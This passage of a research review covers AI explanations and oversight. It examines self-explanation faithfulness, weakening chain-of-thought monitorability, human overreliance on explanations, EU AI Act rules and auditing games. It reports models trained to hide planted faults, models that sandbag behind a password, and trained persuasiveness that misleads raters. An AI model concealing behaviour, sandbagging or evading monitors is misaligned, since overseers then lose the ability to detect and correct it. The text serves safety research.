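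Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Part of this advantage could come from a model having access to its own chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce a separate one, still had a small advantage.

The table also supports a less favourable reading, that most of what observers learned wasn't specific to the model they were predicting, since another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. In each of these substitute explanations, a different model was explaining its own decision, not the decision of the model being predicted. Explanations from an outsider who had studied hundreds of the predicted model's past decisions might have been as useful as the model's own, or more so, but the experiment didn't test this.

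### When every observer is misled

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. Between about 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, with rates of 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these may have been hard cases that the observers would have got wrong without the explanation.

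In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although under its stated principle it should have stayed on course again. A rule of sparing the women fits both decisions, but nothing in the explanation suggested such a rule. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation in the same dilemma.

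Explanations were least useful for these moral dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. All four Gemma models had negative scores on the dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored 33.7% overall but −30.4% on the dilemmas, so a model's explanations can help on average and still do harm on a particular subject.

Matton's study found explanations that hid the influence of social bias, but hidden bias doesn't seem to be the main problem here. In the income data, explanations were misleading more often when the second person had a different education or occupation, and about equally often whether or not race, sex or age changed. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the factors most relevant to the task.

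The results also come from easy conditions. Every question had two possible answers, so the results may not carry over to an agent that can do thousands of different things. The second case was always close to the first, and a further experiment with Qwen3-32B found that explanations helped less as the cases grew further apart, which is a serious limitation when the concern is unfamiliar situations. Finally, a model has no obvious motive to conceal how it diagnosed heart disease, but an agent that has cheated on a test might, and Mayne and colleagues say they don't know how their results relate to such cases.

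### Training models to describe themselves

If models describe themselves poorly because nobody has trained them to do it well, training might help. Guo, Ruis and colleagues tried this in *Introspective Coupling* (2026), mainly on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. They asked the model how its response would change if they removed a particular part of the prompt. Given only a few examples, its description was fully correct 14–18% of the time.

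In one of their three tasks, the prompt was an exam question with a hint such as "Hint: A". Suppose the model answers A with the hint and B without it. The correct description is that the answer would change to B. The researchers collected thousands of these descriptions by running the original model both ways, then trained it to produce them. They also penalised it for answering the exam questions differently from before, so the training minimised:

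loss = error in the descriptions + λ × change in the model's answers

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some answers changed despite the penalty. For example, the trained model might now answer B with or without the hint, so the correct description would be that the answer stays the same. But its training examples described the original model, which followed the hint. If the trained model had only learned to imitate those examples, it would give the outdated description.

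The model usually described its current behaviour rather than the original model's. On exam questions, its descriptions matched its current behaviour 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time. Where the two behaviours conflicted, its descriptions matched the current one 79% of the time. That figure was 82% on a task about judging people's conduct in Reddit stories, where models tend to flatter the person telling the story, and 63% on a task about whether a refusal depended on the user's stated role.

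The researchers also checked whether the trained model had simply become easier to describe. They trained a fresh copy of the original model to describe the trained model. The copy was right only 78.5% of the time, so the trained model had an advantage in describing itself.

Without the penalty, the result reversed, and descriptions fitted the original model better than the current one. Guo and colleagues suspect that the training examples must stay mostly true of the model as it changes. When they kept updating the examples but deliberately made some of them wrong, the effect appeared if at least 70% were right and collapsed at 60%. However, the effect also survived when they used descriptions of a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with the descriptions of Qwen only 53% of the time, though accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. They acknowledge that they can't fully explain when the effect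 occurs.

The researchers also found some evidence inside the model. They copied activations from one prompt into another and measured the effect on both the answer and the description. Changes that shifted one tended to shift the other, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The model may describe its answers by reusing the computation that produces them.

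### Keeping up with new behaviour

Developers often train a model further and change its behaviour in ways they didn't intend, as emergent misalignment shows. A model that could report such changes would be very useful, so Guo and colleagues tested whether models' descriptions of themselves changed to match their new behaviour.

In one experiment, researchers wrote exam questions in nonsense language, so that no model could already favour particular answers. They trained Qwen to give certain answers to these questions while also training it to describe its answers to ordinary questions. The training included no descriptions of its answers to the nonsense questions, but Qwen described them correctly 90.5% of the time, and 79.8% of the time for nonsense questions that were not in its training. A second model, trained in the same self-description but not on the nonsense questions, could only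 guess how Qwen would answer.

They then added more realistic training data, including ordinary chat logs and warm, sympathetic replies of a kind that makes models more sycophantic. In all four of these experiments, the model's descriptions fitted its new behaviour better than its original behaviour. They also fitted the new behaviour better than descriptions from a model that hadn't received the extra data.

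This is promising, but someone still has to choose what to ask about. The bank would learn about the postcode only if it asked what would happen without the postcode. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of question, and they don't know whether broader training would work as well. The method also needs behaviour that varies. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request whatever role the user claims to have, it can learn to predict that a different role would change nothing and be right almost every time.

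They also don't know whether descriptions would remain accurate in a model that had learned to deceive people. They see self-description as a low-effort complement to more rigorous methods that examine activations, some of which also produce results in words. In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to weaken the incentive for concealment. They trained a model to follow its answer with a confession about any instructions it had broken, and rewarded the confession only for honesty, so that admitting to cheating would not reduce the reward for the answer. The model often confessed to things it had hidden in its answer.

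### Visible reasoning is becoming less informative

Companies already use chains of thought to supervise AI agents. Typically, one AI system reviews both another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

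OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading a model's reasoning can be much more effective than checking its actions and outputs alone, but warned that this advantage might not last. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models were poor at following instructions about what their reasoning should contain. This is encouraging because a model that can't control its reasoning text when asked to will probably also struggle to keep things out of that text when no one has asked.

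The outlook had worsened by November, when OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined this kind of control and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Models that predicted text better after pre-training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some changes to model architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that could leave out its reasoning may still write it down. But they expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

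*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports on AISI's tests of leading models before their release. The tests found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models tested solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

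METR's result was reassuring because models had to show their working to use hard hints. That reassurance is weaker now that models can solve a much larger range of problems without written working. According to OpenAI's own report on Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably stop working for its present purpose within a year, and that OpenAI has no promising replacement yet, though the company is investing in other methods.

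Explanations that models write after their answers may be less affected, because they depend less on written reasoning. The Gemma 3 models produced no separate chain of thought, yet explanations from the three larger ones were about as useful to observers as those of GPT-5.2. But Mayne and colleagues tested no model newer than the GPT-5.2 generation, and none that had misbehaved and been asked to explain it.

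## Whether explanations make people better overseers

Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanations helped observers predict its other decisions, but their observers were language models. A loan officer who reviews a model's recommendations must instead decide whether to accept each one. Researchers have tested explanations in jobs like this with thousands of people, and the results are mostly disappointing.

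### What the experiments measure

In the standard experiment, one group does a task such as judging which applicants will repay a loan. A second group does the same task with an AI system's recommendation, and a third gets the recommendation with an explanation. Researchers measure the effect of the explanation by comparing the second and third groups.

Most studies report average accuracy, which can give a misleading picture of oversight. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had seemed to help. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI system, but the system alone was right 87% of the time. When a system is that much better than the people using it, anything that persuades them to agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even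 if it doesn't help them understand anything.

Asking people how much they trust the system is no better, because trust can go up whether or not the system deserves it. For oversight, the important question is how often people catch the system's errors. Researchers usually measure the opposite, overreliance:

overreliance = (wrong recommendations accepted) / (all wrong recommendations)

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

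| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Errors caught | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions in total | 82 | 84 |
| Overreliance | 50% | 70% |

The explanations make the officer more willing to accept the system's recommendations, whether right or wrong. Accuracy rises from 82% to 84%, so the explanations would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy. But the officer now misses four more of the system's errors and makes six fewer mistaken objections. If missing an error costs the bank more than one and a half times as much as a mistaken objection, the bank was better off without the explanations.

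Average accuracy becomes an even worse measure of oversight as systems improve. If a system is right 99% of the time, someone who approves everything without looking will also be right 99% of the time but will never catch an error.

### Explanations that make people agree

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. On the review tasks, participants could earn a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the AI because it scored 84%.

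On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the system's recommendation and its confidence. The combination beat both the person and the system, which is the goal of such teams. Also highlighting the words that had most influenced the system did not improve accuracy, which was 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

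These averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong. Most of the system's mistakes on those reviews were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants learned from them to be more sceptical.

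Better explanations did not solve the problem. On the review tasks, having a person choose the highlights instead of software made no significant difference. Another version of the explanations gave the case for the second most likely answer whenever the system was unsure. People then agreed with the unsure system less often, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy didn't improve.

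*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI system's recommendations, and some saw recommendations with written rationales. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely than those working alone to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. This figure measures the effect of having AI help, not the added effect of the rationales.

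Both groups with AI made better decisions than the evaluators who worked alone. Adding rationales to the AI's recommendations made people comply more but didn't improve their decisions. Evaluators were more likely to go along with a rationale if it was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. Lane and colleagues also found some evidence that rationales led people to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential. That mistake would be hard to discover, because a rejected idea may never be tried.

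### Why a good reason can mislead

Explanations can make people both more and less likely to follow an AI system's wrong advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI system's help, and counted how often they gave up a correct judgement to follow wrong advice. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, which by itself was associated with fewer of these mistakes. But they also made it seem more competent and led people to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both of these were associated with more mistakes. The researchers varied only whether people saw explanations, so they can't be sure that these two perceptions caused the extra mistakes.

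People can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate list of influential words. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* describes an experiment at the University of Texas at Austin in which an AI system guessed from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the system when the explanation highlighted gender-related words than when it highlighted job-related words. But the extra objections were no more accurate, and neither kind of explanation made participants more accurate than no explanation did.

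Participants who saw job-related words often assumed that the system had no gender bias. This is risky, because a system can treat men and women differently without using any obviously gendered word. Even a system that uses gender may still be right about a particular person, so someone who overrules it every time will reject some correct answers.

### The average effect is close to zero

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles. To compare results across tasks, it divides each difference in average accuracy by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

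| Comparison | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| The same, in studies with some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |

If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, AI advice with explanations would raise accuracy by about 5 points compared with no help, and the explanations would account for less than 1 of those points. The 95% confidence interval for the explanations' effect is 0.01 to 0.16 standard deviations, so the effect is probably above zero, but in the best-run studies it was too small to distinguish from chance.

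The type of explanation didn't seem to matter much. Explanations that scored or highlighted influential features had an average effect of 0.11, and those that showed similar past cases had an effect of 0.07. Explanations of what would have to change for the system to give a different answer had an effect of −0.02. These differences could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that whether an explanation suits the task matters more than its type, but could not test this directly with the data.

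Most of the disagreement between studies came from a few unusual results. When Haag removed five of the 68 comparisons, the share of the variation due to real differences between studies fell from 50% to 15%, while the average effect hardly changed. Large benefits in many studies are therefore probably not cancelling out large harms in many others.

But benefits and harms could cancel out within each study, as they did in Bansal and colleagues' study. Haag's analysis covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people caught more errors. It also leaves out studies in which people predicted a model's output, so it doesn't contradict the finding that explanations can help with prediction.

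### Many people barely read them

An explanation can't help someone who ignores it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI system's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. The researchers had meant to study trust, but changed their plans when they saw how little time participants spent on the explanations.

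Participants spent less than five seconds on this step in 44.8% of cases. As a test, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who got that test missed it. The instruction was in the easiest case, where the system agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read further and missing it doesn't mean they were careless. Across the study, the 283 participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the system agreed with them as when it disagreed.

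That is a sensible way to save time, but if the person and the system make the same mistake, the person probably won't read the explanation that might have revealed it.

When the system disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad somewhat, but not very well. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the system's 73%.

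Longer explanations held people's attention but didn't necessarily improve their judgement. Participants spent about four times as long on their final choice with a written explanation as with none, and were more likely to change their minds. Those with no previous experience of AI found the text convincing, but it hardly helped them tell whether the system was right, as they switched 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong.

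Researchers can force people to think harder, for instance by making them wait before they see the explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study in which such measures reduced overreliance but also made people reject more good advice. Participants in that study performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its design by asking users what they preferred could easily choose the wrong one.

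### Mazes and walls

Vasconcelos and colleagues thought overreliance on AI came from a reasonable choice about effort rather than an unavoidable human weakness. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people may as well accept the AI's answer or do the task themselves.

To test this, they gave people mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI system that picked the correct one 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the chosen exit. If the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the error.

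The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The highlighted path reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, presumably because following a path there was so much easier than searching the whole maze.

The researchers then changed how hard the explanation was to check. When they gave the same path as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"), people overrelied as much as with no explanation. When they turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate may not be zero, but the improvement over the other versions was large. Overreliance also fell when the bonus for solving a maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

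These experiments are the best evidence that explanations can improve oversight, although the task was unusually favourable. Every wrong answer came with an explanation that contained a visible error, whereas a bank's model could wrongly refuse an applicant and give a sensible-looking reason. The blue path was even more favourable, because colouring it required software that could detect where the system had gone wrong. A bank with software that could do this for loans could correct the recommendations before any loan officer saw them.

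### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

The results are fairly consistent with the idea that an explanation helps oversight only when it makes the answer easier to verify. People can judge a short beer review by reading it, so the highlighted words save them almost no work. Checking an argument for an answer to a logic question takes as much thought as answering the question. But checking a highlighted path through a large maze is much quicker than searching for one.

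In simplified form, checking a recommendation is worth the effort if:

p × d × L > c

Suppose an officer receives a recommendation that has a 20% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, checking has a 90% chance of revealing the error, and accepting it would lose £100. Checking is then worth up to £18 of the officer's time (0.2 × 0.9 × £100). An explanation can help by reducing the cost of checking or by making checking more likely to reveal an error. It does neither if it only makes the recommendation sound more reasonable, and if it makes the officer underestimate the chance of error, it may stop them from checking at all.

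If the system improves until 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong, the same check is worth only 90p. People who oversee very reliable systems may therefore stop checking even if they are conscientious and well informed. If an undetected error could have very serious consequences, their employer has to make checking extremely easy or give them a separate reason to check.

Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports that Vasconcelos thinks developers have few explanation techniques that make checking much easier than doing the task, and may need to build more.

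An explanation can make an answer easy to check without describing how the system found it. The highlighted path through the maze would be just as useful if the system had guessed the exit and worked out the path afterwards. Conversely, a perfectly faithful account of how a model predicts that a student will drop out doesn't let anyone check whether the student will.

Faithful explanations are more useful to someone checking the system's rule than to someone checking a single answer. If the bank's loan officers knew that the model used postcode and ignored income, they could question its refusal of the nurse without knowing whether she would repay. They would need to know enough about lending to see that the rule was bad. The experiments described so far mostly scored people on individual answers, so they provide less evidence about this use of explanations.

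### Showing the evidence

For many questions, the easiest way to let people check an answer is to show them the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people claims from fact-checking websites, along with a language model's verdict on each claim and its confidence in that verdict. Some participants also got an explanation of the verdict, and others were told why the model was more or less certain. Everyone could click to read the two documents the model had used.

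In an early version of the study, participants had unlimited time to decide whether each claim was true. They often read the documents and ignored the AI system. The researchers then set a five-minute limit per claim and instead asked participants to choose between using the system's prediction and doing more research.

People overwhelmingly rated the documents as the most useful source, whether the system was right or wrong and whether or not they saw an explanation. But they used the documents less when they had an explanation, and went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. Relying on explanations in this way works well if people can tell when one is flawed, but a fluent explanation of a wrong verdict might keep them from looking at the document that contradicts it.

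People who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. The people most likely to accept an error may therefore have been the least likely to look at the evidence. Usefulness ratings don't show how many errors the documents helped people catch.

Putting the evidence on the same screen probably helped. Warren and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when a language model listed its sources, although they clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. The researchers in that experiment had chosen only reliable sources, so the names alone may have been informative. Warren and colleagues removed the source names, but participants still tried to guess how reliable the sources were.

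### Right answers with wrong explanations

A model can also give a correct answer and explain it incorrectly. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The AI's advice was always right. For some participants, though, the explanation described features that were visible in the photograph but characteristic of a different style, so looking at the building didn't expose the mistake.

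| Help received | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI advice | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| AI advice with a correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| AI advice with an incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

While they had help, people with incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people with correct ones, and about as well as people with no explanation. The study provides no evidence on whether people would catch wrong advice, because none of the advice was wrong.

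Spitzer and colleagues also expected incorrect explanations to make people worse at doing the task alone afterwards. Participants who had seen them did score lower, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The evidence of harm was stronger when participants had to describe the three styles in their own words. Those who had seen incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only the advice.

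This matters for oversight because people often learn a job by working with the system they are supposed to check. A trainee loan officer who reads false explanations of correct decisions for a year may get worse at judging later ones. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) also found, in a study of 136 people identifying birds, that incorrect explanations affected how people relied on AI advice.

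### Overseers who know less than the system

In most of these experiments, people could have done the task themselves with enough time. That will be less and less true of people who oversee advanced AI systems. Their oversight will depend on whether they can check answers they couldn't have found themselves.

Overseers can sometimes check a system's answer without understanding how the system found it. Most people would struggle to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. Similarly, a programmer can run tests on code that they could not have written.

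Some explanations let people check only the easy part of an answer. A highlighted path that reaches the exit of a maze without crossing a wall proves that the answer is correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues compare this path to a chess program showing the moves it expects to follow, but those moves don't prove that the program's move is good. A weak player can confirm that each one is legal and still not know whether the opponent has a better reply.

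People who can't check an answer tend to judge it by how it is written. In experiments published in 2025 by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, participants read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, although the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers changed the wording to reflect how confident the model was.

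Training can make this worse. In work presented in 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied models trained to produce answers that human raters approved of. Raters with a few minutes per answer approved more of the trained models' answers, but those answers were no more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on a reading task and by 18 points on a programming task. Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, but the training rewarded them for convincing raters, whether or not their answers were correct.

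One possible solution is to have a second AI system argue against the first. If the opponent can point to the specific sentence or step that is wrong, the overseer has much less to check. In a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people judged disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change somewhat more accurately after reading a debate between two AI systems than after consulting a single one. But Bansal and colleagues found that giving people arguments for both answers didn't raise their accuracy. A debate probably helps only if it reduces the dispute to something the person can check and the honest side is good enough at finding the flaw.

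Lane and colleagues studied a harder type of problem, because nobody can confirm on the spot whether an early-stage innovation will succeed. Their rationales contained nothing as easy to check as whether a path through a maze crosses a wall, so it isn't surprising that evaluators went by how coherent the rationales were. Many important decisions about AI, such as whether a long-term plan is safe, may be more like judging an innovation than checking a maze.

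### What European law expects

The European Union's AI Act relies partly on people understanding AI systems well enough to oversee them. Three of its articles matter most here, and they apply to "high-risk" uses, which include assessing whether someone is creditworthy:

- **Article 13** requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately.
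- **Article 14** requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.
- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

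Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the EU's AI Act were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main high-risk rules, including Articles 13 and 14. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments provisionally agreed that these rules would apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which the delay also covers.

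The experiments only weakly support the idea that transparency leads to effective oversight. Loan officers given clear explanations and a button for overruling the model might still accept most of its errors. Telling them about automation bias may not help much if they don't have time to check its recommendations. Article 14 rightly calls for effective oversight but doesn't specify what share of errors overseers should catch.

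A bank could measure this directly by mixing applications with known wrong recommendations into its officers' normal work, with safeguards to protect real applicants, and counting how many the officers caught with and without explanations. That would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a document describing how the explanations work.

Article 86 serves a different purpose, because a refused applicant isn't overseeing the model. The applicant wants to know whether to challenge the decision or what to change before applying again. Experiments on loan officers' accuracy don't measure whether explanations help with this. But the explanation still has to be accurate about whatever the applicant might act on. A list of influential features may not be, as happened with the applicant who wondered whether a raise would help.

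The case for these rules depends partly on whether explanations are valuable only for their results. If they are, as Krishnan's argument suggests, a law should require them only where they lead to better decisions, more caught errors or successful appeals. On the evidence so far, many explanations offered to overseers would not qualify, and the money might be better spent on tests or on showing people the underlying evidence. Others think that someone who has been refused a loan is owed a reason even if it changes nothing, much as a court owes a defendant the reasons for its verdict. This is a plausible defence of Article 86 but not of Article 14, because the purpose of oversight is to catch and correct errors.

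## Whether looking inside a model helps auditors find hidden faults

An auditor looks for unreported faults in the model itself, usually before the developer releases it, rather than checking individual recommendations. This is the job Amodei had in mind for his "MRI for AI". Researchers can measure how well auditors do this only if they already know what is wrong with the model, so they use auditing games, in which one team trains a hidden fault into a model and other people or AI agents try to find it.

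### The model that liked chocolate in recipes

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Marks's team put the fault in the model. The team first trained the model on invented documents about a paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. It also acted on some of the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high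 scores from reward models, not just 47 separate habits.

In an auditing game, four teams tried to find a model's hidden fault. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and search its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts meant to expose the fault, and searches of the training data. Amodei cited the game as practical experience of using interpretability to find flaws. But the successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

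Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes a rerun of the game with AI agents, which can play it many times without remembering the answer. A single agent won 13% of the time and often got stuck on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning.

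According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, the agents in that study succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the fake Oxford documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. Such a search is still useful, but it won't help with a fault that no document describes.

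### Fifty-six models with something to hide

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test than one model with one fault. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that describe it or on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, one of which was tougher because it also penalised confessions. These combinations give the 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

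The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right, which is a fairly lenient standard.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The target continues plain text, outside any chat | 58.0% with a helper |
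| The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% with a helper |
| The agent writes the first words of the target's reply | 51.6% with a helper |
| The same three tools | 34.5–35.0% without a helper |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned the results. None of the three best tools uses the target model's internals.

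Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that look inside the model. On the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with tougher training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. In the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the tougher training, no tool of any kind beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

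Internal tools helped in some cases, although the averages don't show it. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With plain conversation, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs on an easy model. With a sparse autoencoder it did so in 8, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, but in 15 with each of two conversational tools with helpers. Another target gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this. It did so in 15 of 16 runs by having the target write users' messages, because the invented users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

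### Good evidence that the investigator doesn't use

A tool that produced good evidence by itself often failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents sometimes ignored the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where they had no helper but could make the target continue plain text, they never used that option.

Other tools misled the auditing agents. Agents that read the records of automated test conversations questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of those runs they used their questions to test ideas from the records, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty misled them more, because the steered models often produced false confessions.

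Agents also failed to form the right hypothesis from a clue. For the models that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a strong hint, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

Something similar happened to the loan officers and other overseers in the previous section, who did no better when given explanations. The agents' problem may be easier to fix, since Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to need less help. Their results are still a reason not to judge an interpretability tool by whether its output contains the answer, because a person who already knows the answer will easily spot it.

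### A game the auditors lost

Every AuditBench model had a planted fault, so an auditor who suspected that a model had one was always right. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included models that did not sandbag. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. Two of the five models in the paper's main game did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were decoys, which performed normally but might have odd habits such as using too many double negatives.

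The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging. Flipping a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

Looking inside the models helped somewhat. The probes correctly detected deception in one sandbagger across many tests, which made them much more effective than reading transcripts. But the double negatives also triggered the probes, and the auditors couldn't tell which detections were correct.

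In a second round, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the other models too, so it was an imperfect way to detect sandbagging, and the auditors still got only two of five right. A developer may not mind, because if a small amount of training brings out every model's full performance, it is less important to know which models were sandbagging, or how.

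### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Auditors often know what they are looking for, and then they have a choice of internal tools. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · a + b

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and bias b so that the score is high when, say, a user's request is harmful. Another option is to run the activations through a sparse autoencoder first and build the probe from a few of its features. This ought to work better on unfamiliar inputs, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts has fewer ways to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

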